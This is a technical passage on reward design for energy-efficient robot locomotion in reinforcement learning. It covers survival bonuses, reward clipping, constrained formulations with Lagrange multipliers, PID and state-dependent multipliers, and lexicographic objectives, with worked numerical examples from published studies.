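An energy weight that suits a trained robot can prevent an untrained one from learning to walk. At the start of training, the robot cannot walk, so moving uses energy and earns almost no reward. If the penalty is large, the robot may learn to keep still before it discovers that walking earns a higher reward.

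Aractingi and colleagues ran into this problem because standing still reduced several of their penalties at once. They solved it by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The agent first learned to follow the speed command in any way it could, then refined its movement. Policies trained without the gradual rise had low penalties but followed the command less accurately, and their results varied more from run to run.

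Raising λ on a preset schedule helps the agent find a good policy, but it does not change which policy is best under the final weight. In the example with three policies, raising λ slowly to 3.1 would let the robot learn to run and then to walk, but standing would be the best policy once λ reached 3.1. The robot would keep walking only if training failed to find that better policy.

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, let the robot's performance set the weight instead. They trained simulated human bodies with 18 to 90 muscles to walk at 1.2 metres per second. A strong penalty on muscle activity from the start made performance collapse, even when the same penalty led to efficient walking later in training. Their solution, *effort weight adaptation*, starts with a weight of zero. An earlier account, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and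 colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, sets out the rule. After each episode, the software updates a running average of the task return, compares it with a threshold and does one of three things:

- If the average is below the threshold, it lowers the weight by one step.
- If the average has only recently risen above the threshold, it keeps the weight and makes future steps smaller.
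- If the average has been above the threshold for some time, it raises the weight by one step.

The energy weight rises while the body walks well and falls when it walks poorly. Because the weight changes in smaller steps after each recovery, its swings should shrink over time.

A changing weight complicates learning from stored experience, because the stored rewards were calculated with old weights. Schumacher and colleagues therefore recalculate the effort penalty with the current weight each time training reuses a stored step.

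The same rule and settings worked for four bodies in two simulators. The weight rose more slowly and levelled off at lower values for the more complex bodies, so no single fixed weight would have matched the rule's values for all four. With a constant weight, muscle activity was sometimes low, but the gait looked less human.

Rewarding low effort also let the simulated bodies overextend their knees and rest on the joint limits, which kept the leg straight with little muscle activity. The team added a penalty for forces that would hurt a person. They concluded that minimizing energy is not enough to produce a human gait when the learning algorithm is this flexible. This qualifies the more optimistic result from Fu and colleagues' four-legged robot.

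Effort weight adaptation removes the need to choose the final weight by hand, but the designer still has to set the threshold, the smoothing of the average, the size of the first step and the rate at which steps shrink. The threshold matters most, because it determines how much task performance the designer will give up for lower effort. This may be easier to judge than a penalty per unit of energy, but the rule only tracks an average, so performance in individual episodes can still fall below the threshold. Schumacher and colleagues also tuned four other weights by comparing the results with recordings of human walking, and they capped the signal to each muscle at half its maximum.

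In a later comparison, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*) found that effort weight adaptation made training less stable. Performance rose and fell as the weight changed, and many of the low-effort policies saved during training could not keep walking for a full episode. Their own method keeps the effort term fixed and reduces the credit for current and future rewards whenever the gait breaks a limit, such as a speed range or a maximum force on the foot. They note that without those limits, the lowest-effort policy would be not to walk.

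On the 90-muscle body, the two methods had similar best matches with human gait, 62.9 percent for the new method and 64.6 percent for effort weight adaptation. The new method reached its best match after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for effort weight adaptation. The exact figures are uncertain because each method had only three runs, but the new method's training was visibly smoother. It still required some tuning. Milosevic and colleagues set the limits separately for each body and gradually increased the strength of the penalty over the first five million steps.

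## Keeping the training reward above zero

A robot can avoid an energy penalty by standing still or by falling over. In most walking simulations, a fall ends the episode, which stops any further penalties. If the reward is negative at every step, the policy with the highest return is to fall as soon as possible. Designers usually prevent this by keeping the reward positive, but some ways of doing so make the robot more likely to learn to stand still.

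### Three policies under four rewards

Suppose an episode lasts at most 1,000 time steps. Per time step, a walking robot earns 0.5 for following its speed command (tracking) and loses 0.7 in penalties for energy use and rough movement. A standing robot earns nothing for tracking and loses 0.1 per time step, because holding the body up takes torque. A third robot walks for ten time steps and then falls. The table shows their undiscounted returns under the plain reward and three altered versions.

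| Policy | Tracking − penalty | Survival bonus of 1 per step | Negative totals set to zero | Tracking × exp(−penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | −200 | 800 | 0 | **248** |
| Stand | −100 | **900** | 0 | 0 |
| Fall at step 10 | **−2** | 8 | 0 | 2.5 |

Without a survival bonus, falling is the best choice by a wide margin. Adding the bonus makes falling the worst choice, but standing still beats walking by the same 100 points as before.

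Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return by c times the number of steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If a fall can end the episode, policies that stay upright gain more. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, a bonus of 1 per step totals 100 from any point onward, so it works like a single penalty of 100 for falling.

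In the example, any bonus above 0.2 makes walking better than falling, but no bonus can make it better than standing, because walking and standing both last 1,000 steps and earn the same total bonus. Walking is better than standing only if the tracking reward exceeds 0.6, the difference between their penalties.

Negative rewards do not cause this problem if the episode ends only when the work is done. *Online GPU Energy Optimization with Switching-Aware Bandits* (Xu, Videau and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that sets the clock speed of a supercomputer's graphics processors. Its reward is minus the energy used, multiplied by a measure of how hard the processor's cores are working, so it is never positive. But the controller cannot quit a job early, and running too slowly wastes energy. One program used 128 kilojoules at 1.6 gigahertz and 120 at 1.1, but 127 at 0.8 because it took much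 longer to finish.

An episode that ends at a time limit needs different treatment from one that ends in a fall. In their 2021 work on fast training, Rudin and colleagues stopped each episode after 20 seconds. When time ran out, their software added an estimate of the rewards the robot would have earned if it had continued, but it added nothing after a fall. Adding the estimate raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

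Some methods punish an agent by taking away its future reward. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy example movements, a character that falls receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. In *CaT* (2024), the further a legged robot exceeds a limit on its behaviour, the more likely it is to lose its future rewards. Both methods depend on future rewards being positive, because an agent would benefit from losing negative ones.

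### Survival bonuses in practice

Mahankali and colleagues, who rank speed ahead of energy, added a survival bonus because a negative energy reward could teach their robot to end the episode early. Their energy cost is the sum of mechanical power, motor heating and a constant 42 for the battery, minus the survival bonus of 200. Training multiplies this cost by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. The energy term is therefore positive whenever mechanical power and heating add up to less than 158, whatever the weight. At a weight of 0.005, one of the values they tested, a robot that only stayed upright could collect up to 0.79 per step from this term, compared with 1.5 for perfect tracking on flat ground.

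Agarwal and colleagues gave their camera-guided robot a bonus of 1 per step so that it would put survival ahead of following commands in difficult situations. Walking at the commanded 0.35 metres per second on rough terrain earned another 2.45 per step, before penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring penalties, standing forever would be worth 100 and walking forever 345. If the robot reaches a gap it might fail to cross, stopping becomes the better choice once the chance of falling exceeds about 71 percent. Without the bonus, stopping would be worth nothing, so any chance of getting across would justify the attempt.

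Policies can become too cautious. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tend to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. To counter this, the paper adds a reward whenever the robot's forward speed is within a set band around the commanded speed.

Standard simulated benchmarks show the same problem. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simple policies by trying small random changes and moving towards those that raised the return. Survival bonuses built into some of the tasks led to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the team subtracted the bonus during training. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. The simulated body fell forward when the bonus was too small and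 balanced without taking a step when it was too large.

Survival bonuses remain in use. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a constant reward at each step to discourage early termination and keep the total positive. An unofficial guide to training code for the Unitree G1 humanoid, zeulewan's *Parameter Tuning Guide*, lists a weight of 0.15 for staying alive and 1.0 for following the commanded speed. With a bonus this small, most of the available reward still depends on moving as commanded. Fu and colleagues avoided rewarding the robot for standing still, because their bonus only cancels a stationary robot's speed error.

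### Setting negative totals to zero

The training package LeggedGym-Ex has an option, "only_positive_rewards", that replaces a negative total reward with zero. The code in its *Developing Custom Reward Functions* applies this option after multiplying each reward term by its weight and adding up the results. It also keeps a separate running sum of each term before the replacement, so the designer can still see how large the penalties are.

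This replacement, called clipping, removes the advantage of falling without rewarding the robot for standing. If the walking penalty in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.7, walking would earn 0.1 per step, or 100 in total, and standing would still earn zero. But with the original penalty, all three policies earn zero, so the reward doesn't steer training toward any of them. Such ties are most likely early in training, when the robot tracks poorly and moves roughly.

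Clipping also means that once a step's total reward reaches zero, using more energy on that step doesn't lower it further. Suppose a robot gets 0.5 for tracking on each of two steps, and its energy penalties must add up to 1.0. If it spreads the effort evenly, both steps total zero. If it puts all the effort into one step, that step is clipped from −0.5 to zero and the other gets 0.5. The energy use is the same, but the reward favours short bursts of effort, which can strain motors.

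### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Multiplying a non-negative task reward by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot make it negative. In the last column of the table, the factor is exp(−penalty), which is 1 when there is no penalty and shrinks towards zero as the penalty grows. Walking earns 0.248 per step, about half of its tracking reward, while standing earns zero because it has no tracking reward.

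This solves both problems only if a robot that stands still earns no tracking reward. Many robots are trained with a smoother reward, such as the one Rudin and colleagues used in 2021, exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is in metres per second. With this formula, a standing robot earns 2 percent of the maximum when the commanded speed is 1 metre per second, but 37 percent when it is 0.5 metres per second. A robot could therefore earn a large share of the tracking reward by standing still when commands are slow.

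Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, used a product with no tracking term at all. They trained a two-legged and a four-legged robot in simulation with the reward

reward = survival × (1 − power share) × (1 − torque share)

where the shares compare the robot's current mechanical power and torque with their maximum values. A robot at half of both maximums would earn 0.25 per step. Survival is 1 while the robot's centre of mass stays close to a moving reference and 0 otherwise. The reference comes from a simple model of running, a weight bouncing on a spring, and it sets limits on height and speed. Leaving those limits ends the episode.

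A robot that stands still breaks the limit on forward speed and loses all later reward, so the energy factors can favour efficient movement without making it worthwhile to stop. The team's approach depends on having a suitable reference motion.

### Paying for the task only at the end

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) delayed the task reward. Their four-legged robot had six seconds to reach a target up to five metres away, and it earned the task reward only during the last second, based on how close it was. Penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movement applied throughout.

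When a robot is trained to follow a speed command, slowing down to save effort immediately lowers its tracking reward. When the task reward comes only at the end, the robot can choose any route and gait that reaches the target in time, so it can reduce its penalties without losing task reward. Policies trained this way could climb stairs with steps 0.4 metres high in at least 95 percent of attempts, compared with 0.22 metres for policies trained to follow a speed command. They also used less energy, measured by squared torque.

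But the robot learned to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment, because discounting makes a penalty count for less the later it comes. Suppose a robot acts 50 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 and receives no penalty for standing. Walking steadily for five seconds at a penalty of 1 per step gives a total penalty of about 92 after discounting. Waiting four seconds and then sprinting for one at a penalty of 10 per step gives about 53, although it uses twice as much energy. Rudin and colleagues note that real energy use should not be discounted. They added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot was nearly stationary and more than half a metre from its target.

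Giving the task reward only late in the episode also made training less reliable. Changing the random seed, which determines the chance events in training, could make a run fail. To help the robot find the target, the team rewarded movement towards it until the task reward reached half its maximum. The period when the robot could receive the task reward also had to be long enough to make it stop at the target. Otherwise it learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would crash a real robot.

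A later system, *Agile But Safe* (2024), also rewards reaching the goal late in the episode. It still penalizes stalling, with a weight of 20, compared with 60 for each of its two position rewards.

### When failure earns a positive reward

*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong et al., 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which teams trained a simulated person with an artificial leg to walk at changing speeds and in changing directions. In the final round, each of up to 1,000 time steps scored 10 points, minus the squared error in velocity and a small penalty for muscle effort. An agent could therefore score well by standing still, though the episode ended early if the model fell.

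At the starting target of 1.25 metres per second, standing still has a squared error of about 1.56, so it would score about 8.4 per step, or 8,400 over a full episode if the target stayed the same. The winning team scored 9,981. One team's early agent, which walked but fell in 36 percent of test episodes, averaged 8,355, about the same as standing still. Another team found that a version of its agent scored relatively well by mostly standing still.

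Mattias Ljungström, who finished fourth, found that his agents learned to stand still instead of walking. He multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped the result at 12, so standing earned about −2 per step while perfect walking still earned 10. Falling then scored better than standing, but walking scored much better than either. The third-placed team found that always-positive rewards slowed learning significantly, so it subtracted 8 from the reward and divided the result by 10. Standing then earned about 20 percent as much as perfect walking, compared with 84 percent under the official rule.

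The training reward can therefore be positive even when the task score is negative. In the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment, a defender that never moved would have earned 0.5 at every step. If the attacker then grabbed the flag and carried it home, the defender's training return would still have been positive, but its game score would have been −3.

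## Setting limits: an energy budget or a floor under the task score

A designer can set a minimum task score instead of shaping the training reward and hoping that a good score follows. In capture the flag, for example, the defender could use as little energy as possible while averaging at least 10 game points. The limit can also apply to energy, so that the agent aims for the best score on an average power budget of 1,000 watts. Either way, anyone can check whether the trained policy meets the limit. An energy weight doesn't set a limit to check against. Wang and colleagues point out that designers learn how much power a weight leads to only after training, and have to search for a new weight for each vehicle and task.

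Unlike a weight, a limit in watts still selects the same best policy after the designer rescales the task reward. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) argue in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that a minimum speed or a maximum energy cost is more intuitive to choose than a coefficient. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ECO*, a paper on humanoid robots, that trying a single coefficient can take hours or days of training.

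### What each kind of limit protects

Problems of this kind are *constrained Markov decision processes*, the subject and title of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the setting as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The agent observes states, takes actions and earns rewards as usual, but each step can also have costs, and the designer limits their expected value. With energy as the secondary goal, there are two forms:

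- With an *energy budget*, the agent maximizes its expected task score while its expected energy use stays at or below a limit.
- With a *task floor*, the agent minimizes its expected energy use while its expected task score stays at or above a limit.

"Expected" means averaged over many episodes. Energy can be measured as a discounted total or as an average per step. The average suits a battery better, because a discounted total mostly reflects the first few seconds.

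A limit on either energy or score protects only that quantity, so the other can still get worse. In the earlier example, a robot could stand (score 0, energy 10), walk (60, 30) or run (100, 90), and walking and running took twice as much energy on hills. The table shows the best results if the robot can also choose randomly among the three for each episode.

| Limit | On flat ground | On hills |
|---|---|---|
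| Energy budget of 45 | Score 70, energy 45 | Score 42, energy 45 |
| Task floor of 70 | Score 70, energy 45 | Score 70, energy 90 |

The two limits are equivalent on flat ground. On hills, the energy budget makes the robot stand still in 30 percent of episodes, while the score floor makes it use twice the energy. With a budget of 10, the robot would never move. Wang and colleagues saw a milder loss when they simulated a vehicle designed for both air and water. A tight power budget lowered its success rate at holding its position from 71 to 56 percent.

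A designer who needs the agent to keep doing its job should set a floor under the task score, either alone or alongside an energy budget. The floor should apply to the real task score. Its level matters because, in capture the flag, a defender that makes only retrieval tags would meet a floor of zero.

### From a limit to an adjustable weight

On flat ground, the way to average 70 points that uses the least energy is to run in 25 percent of episodes and walk in 75 percent. The average score is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70, although most episodes score only 60. The average energy use is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45.

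Training algorithms usually find such solutions with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that training adjusts until the policy meets the limit. For the floor of 70, call the multiplier μ and define

L = energy + μ × (70 − score), with μ at or above zero

This expression is the *Lagrangian*. If a policy scores at least 70, the second term is never positive, so the largest value L can take as μ varies is the policy's energy use. If the policy scores below 70, L grows without limit as μ increases. The policy whose largest L is smallest is therefore the one that uses the least energy while meeting the floor.

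A training algorithm works in the opposite order. It fixes μ and looks for the policy with the lowest L. Since 70μ is the same for every policy, this amounts to maximizing μ × score − energy, which is an ordinary weighted reward. The lowest L can never exceed the energy use of a policy that meets the floor, so each value of μ gives a lower bound on the energy required:

| μ | Stand | Walk | Run | Lower bound |
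|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **10** | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | **40** | 60 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 115 | **45** | **45** | 45 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | **30** | 30 |

The highest bound, 45, is exactly the energy that the mixture of walking and running uses. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the best bound matches the true optimum in constrained reinforcement learning generally, so working in the opposite order gives the same optimum.

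Dividing the reward by μ turns it into score − energy/μ, so a multiplier of 1.5 is the same as an energy weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, the weight at which walking and running tied earlier. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that a penalty with a fixed weight amounts to a constraint whose multiplier never changes. They let the multiplier vary instead, and set a floor on the return an agent earns when an adversary distorts its observations.

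### Training PPO with a multiplier

For an energy budget, the multiplier λ is an energy weight that changes during training. Wang and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. Run the current policy in many simulated vehicles and record task reward and power separately.
2. Use two neural networks, one predicting future task reward and the other future power, to work out each action's two *advantages*: how much more reward, and how much more power, followed than expected.
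3. Combine them as (reward advantage) − λ × (power advantage), and use PPO to make actions with a high combined advantage more likely.
4. Update both networks with the new data.
5. Change the multiplier to λ + η × (average power − budget), where η is a small step size, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

The multiplier rises while the policy is over its budget and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

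Predicting reward and power separately helps because λ can change quickly, and a single network predicting reward minus λ times power would be out of date after every change. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate predictions for this reason. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise cause large, destabilizing changes to the policy.

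For a task floor, the combined advantage is μ × (score advantage) − (energy advantage), and μ rises while the score is below the floor. Wang and colleagues start λ at its minimum, while Bohez and colleagues, who use a floor, start their multiplier at its maximum. Both choices make the agent train mainly on the task at first, much like the gradually rising energy weights that other teams use.

### Why training can swing back and forth

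In the three-policy example, the multiplier μ keeps cycling. Suppose each round of training finds the best policy for the current μ and then adds 0.01 × (70 − score) to μ. When μ is 1.55, the robot runs and scores 100, so μ falls by 0.3 to 1.25. The robot then walks and scores 60, so μ rises by 0.1 a round, to 1.35, 1.45 and 1.55, and the robot runs again. It runs in one round out of four, so its average over training is exactly 70 points and 45 units of energy, the same as the best mixture. But a designer who keeps only the final policy gets a robot that always walks and misses the floor, or one that always runs and uses twice the necessary energy.

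Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this can happen with multiplier methods in general. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in a third. Any fixed weights either favour a division of time that breaks a requirement or make every division equally good. They instead train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and keep updating the multiplier while the agent operates. The robot would then keep alternating between walking and running. Assuming that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, they prove that the long-run averages meet every limit and that the loss on the main objective shrinks with the step size.

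Delay causes swings even when a single policy could meet the limit. The usual update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost has come back down to the limit. At that moment λ is at its peak, which pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ then takes time to fall. Stooke and colleagues recognized this as *integral control*, a method that engineers have long known to oscillate when poorly tuned. They replaced it with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

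λ = K₁ × (current excess) + K₂ × (sum of past excesses) + K₃ × (latest rise in cost)

If the result is negative, λ is zero. The current excess makes λ rise and fall immediately with the cost. The sum of past excesses keeps λ high enough for the policy to stay within the limit in the long run. The latest rise in cost lets λ increase before the policy breaks the limit.

The team tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur costs for touching hazards. With the usual update, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. Adding the term for the current excess damped the oscillations and kept returns high across a wide range of settings. Making the usual update much faster also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

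A PID controller adds settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, and works less reliably with several limits at once. In a test with multiple constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly stable. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but it has so far been tested only in simulation. Damping also cannot resolve the three-policy example. With a constant multiplier, walking and running tie for best only at 1.5, and the tie does not steer training towards the right mixture.

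*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the same mathematics as bang-bang control. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier λ minimizes λ × (limit − cost). This expression is linear in λ, so the best λ is zero when the cost is below the limit and the highest allowed value when the cost is above it. Adding a term in λ² makes the response gradual, just as a squared cost on actions makes a motor's force gradual, but the penalty still begins only once the policy exceeds the limit.

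Their own method combines the λ² term with a second cost estimate, which gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. The penalty can then begin while the policy is still within the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the limit, so the policy may leave part of its budget unused.

### A floor under the task score in practice

Bohez and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a task floor to prevent bang-bang control. They ruled out methods that keep a policy within its limits from the start, because an untrained robot scores below any useful floor. A multiplier can work with an untrained policy. It begins high, so the agent learns the task first, and falls once the score exceeds the floor.

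They also use a neural network to vary the multiplier with the robot's state. A single multiplier controls only the overall average, so a robot could meet a minimum speed by alternating between too fast and too slow. With a multiplier for each state, the expected discounted reward from every state the robot visits must be at least as high as if the robot earned exactly the floor at every step. This is stricter than a floor on the overall average, but individual episodes can still fall short because the requirement applies to an expectation.

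The team first tried three standard simulated tasks with a maximum reward of 1 per step and a floor of 0.9. The table gives average reward and control effort over whole episodes. The benchmark's own reward includes a fixed bonus for low effort.

| Task | Task floor | Benchmark's own reward | No effort term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 0.891, effort 0.30 | 0.895, effort 0.73 | 0.885, effort 1.92 |
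| Humanoid standing | 0.961, effort 5.6 | 0.952, effort 27.5 | 0.964, effort 37.2 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.869, effort 21.6 | 0.957, effort 29.6 | 0.953, effort 26.8 |

In the standing task, the floor cut effort by 80 percent compared with the benchmark's reward, without lowering the score. In the walking task, the humanoid saved effort by slowing down until its reward was close to the floor. Its reward averaged slightly below 0.9 over the whole episode, because it had to get its balance at the start, and 0.903 over the second half. An agent with a floor gains nothing by exceeding it when a higher score takes more energy, so the designer has to choose a score that is good enough.

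The main experiment used a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, on rough ground. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was motor power plus a penalty for collisions between the legs and the body. For comparison, the team trained policies with four fixed weights and stopped rewarding speed above the target. A fixed weight of 0.001 came closest to every target, so the table shows results for that weight. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

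| Target speed (m/s) | Best fixed weight | Task floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 m/s, 104 W | 0.11 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.2 | 0.19 m/s, 210 W | 0.23 m/s, 107 W |
| 0.3 | 0.36 m/s, 155 W | 0.34 m/s, 90 W |
| 0.4 | 0.46 m/s, 196 W | 0.45 m/s, 133 W |
| 0.5 | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

With the floor, the robot met every target and used about a third to a half less power at all but the lowest speed. The fixed weights were quite far apart, and at the next one up, 0.003, the robot stood still at every target, so a value in between might have narrowed the gap. The policies trained with a floor also did not always use as little power as possible. The policy trained for 0.1 metres per second used 127 watts, while the one trained for 0.3 used 90 and would also have met the 0.1 floor.

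When the team rewarded speed without an upper limit, a weight of 0.003 again produced a robot that stood still, while 0.001 produced one that ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second. None of the four weights gave a moderate speed.

Varying the multiplier by state also made training steadier. With a single multiplier and a floor of 0.5 metres per second, the robot swung between moving too slowly and too fast before settling. With state-dependent multipliers, it stayed closer to the target and used slightly less power.

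*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a multiplier network makes oscillation worse, partly because it can carry heavy penalties over from dangerous states to safe ones nearby. To counter this, the paper adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since the multiplier a robot needs probably varies less across a rough field than at the edge of a hazard.

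Bohez and colleagues also trained a single Minitaur policy to follow any target speed up to 0.5 metres per second. The robot stayed within 0.05 metres per second of its targets, but at 0.5 it used 361 watts, compared with 143 for the policy trained only for that speed. Given a target of 0.6, outside the training range, it fell short and used 774 watts. It changed speed mainly by changing its stride length, and very long strides made its legs collide with its body.

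The method also worked on a real robot arm, in a task without an energy term. The arm had to reach a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera at least 95 percent of the time. Training put all the weight on visibility until the arm met that floor, then shifted about 80 percent of the weight to reaching the target.

### Other ways to enforce a limit

Several methods do without an adjustable multiplier:

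- *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) allows only small changes to the policy at each update, and picks one that it predicts will stay within the limit. It requires more computation than a multiplier, and Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in Safety Gym in which simple multiplier methods did as well or better.
- *Interior-point policy optimization* (IPO) adds a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit from inside. It usually needs a policy that already meets the limit, which makes it a poor match for a task floor.
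- *Penalized proximal policy optimization* (P3O) charges a fixed price for each unit by which the policy breaks the limit, and nothing while the policy stays within it.
- *Constraint-rectified policy optimization* (CRPO) improves the reward while the policy meets all its limits, and otherwise switches to reducing one of the costs that are too high.

P3O's approach would make the mixture strictly best in the three-policy example, instead of merely tied. If each point by which the average score falls below 70 adds a penalty of 2 units, always walking totals 30 + 20 = 50, always running totals 90, and the mixture totals 45. Any penalty above 1.5 units per point gives this result. Between 1/3 and 1.5 the robot would only walk, and below 1/3 it would only stand, so it would miss the floor either way. The designer still has to choose the penalty, but it only needs to be large enough. Huang and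 colleagues tried IPO, P3O, CRPO and PPO with a multiplier on a humanoid robot, and chose PPO with a multiplier.

### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose the designer sets a floor of 110 for the robot that scores at most 100. The robot runs in every episode and still falls 10 points short, so with a step size of 0.01, μ keeps rising by 0.1 every round. By the time μ reaches 50, energy accounts for only about 2 percent of the combined objective, and the robot effectively ignores energy even though the designer wanted a high score with little waste.

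An energy budget that is too low to meet can stop the robot from doing its task. If the budget is 5 and standing uses 10, the penalty weight λ rises until the task reward hardly matters, and the robot stands still but remains over budget. If the budget covers the total for an episode and a fall ends the episode, the robot may learn to fall over immediately.

Capping the multiplier keeps the numbers manageable but does not make the limit achievable. If the multiplier stays at its cap while the policy keeps breaking the limit, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the agent may still be learning. Slow learning can also let the multiplier grow so large that it takes a long time to fall. If μ has climbed to 20 by the time the robot learns to run, and then falls by only 0.3 a round, the robot runs for about 60 rounds before energy affects its choice of gait. A lower cap shortens this delay.

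A floor under the task score can be achievable overall but impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that hangs down cannot earn the reward for being upright until it has swung up. Bohez and colleagues suggest letting the floor vary with the state in such tasks.

The guarantee from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does not cover a limit of exactly zero on a quantity that can't be negative, such as the number of falls, because no policy can meet that limit with room to spare. The multiplier on falling rises with each fall and never comes back down. Training can still work with such a limit. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) used constraints instead of a reward to train a Sony robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up. The robot had to finish with each joint almost exactly in its target position, and its chance of falling had to be zero.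 It learned to stand, while policies trained with five hand-written rewards did not reach the upright pose.

Designers often do not know in advance which limits a robot can meet. Huang and colleagues found their energy limit by adjusting it in steps and retraining, so they still had to search, but over amounts of energy instead of weights.

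## Ranking the task first and saving energy only where it costs nothing

A task floor requires a number. Many designers want the robot to do the task as well as possible and use no more energy than that takes, which is easier to state. This goal contains no weight or limit in watts, so it stays the same when the designer measures energy in different units or gives the robot a more strenuous task. A weight may have to change with the task. Peri and colleagues found that an energy weight of 0.1 worked well when a simulated dog had to walk, but made it crawl when it should have run.

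Ranking the task above energy use suits jobs in which success matters far more than saving energy. An inspection robot that misses a gas leak has failed at its job, however little power it used. Ranking also prevents the tradeoff seen in the capture-the-flag experiment, where the defender with the energy term stood still more often and scored about half as much.

### Dictionary order

*Lexicographic order* ranks policies by task score and uses energy only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With more than two goals, the first goal on which two policies differ determines which ranks higher. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the usual way to solve such problems, which is to find the best achievable value of the first goal, add a constraint that keeps it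 there, optimize the second goal, and continue down the list.

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) is an early use of lexicographic order in reinforcement learning. Its example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so a donkey that will not risk losing either plate stays in the middle and starves. The paper puts eating first, but counts food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie on the first goal, and the best of them is the one that loses the fewest plates. Applied to a robot, this *thresholded* lexicographic order compares policies by min(task score, threshold) first and by energy use second.

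Without a threshold, strict order often leaves no room to save energy. In the earlier example, a robot could stand (score 0, energy 10), walk (60, 30) or run (100, 90). Strict order selects running, while a threshold of 60 selects walking. If the robot could also sprint (100.1, 900), strict order would select sprinting, which uses ten times as much energy as running to score 0.1 points more. As Gábor and colleagues note, a second goal is useful only when the main one has several optimal solutions, and exact ties are rare when scores can take any value.

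A threshold works like the task floor described earlier, except when no policy can reach it. If no policy can score 110, a floor of 110 leaves the problem without a solution, whereas a threshold of 110 selects the policy with the highest score.

Designers can also set a tolerance. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every policy whose score on the first goal is within ε of the best, then optimizes the next goal among those policies. With ε = 1, the robot runs instead of sprinting. The designer doesn't need to know the best score in advance, but must choose ε and so decide how much performance to give up for energy, a decision strict ranking was supposed to avoid.

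When there are only a few policies, a very small energy weight gives the same result as ranking the task strictly first. With the sprint included, any λ below about 0.00012 works. Across a continuous range of policies, there may be no weight small enough. A tiny weight is also hard to train with, because random variation in the task reward can hide the energy term.

Training needs a method that respects the order of the objectives at each update. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present a family of such algorithms and prove that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, however, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe existing approaches as heuristics, because the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states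 that follow it, does not apply. They also report that some agents trained this way never reach their goal.

### A second policy that sets the standard

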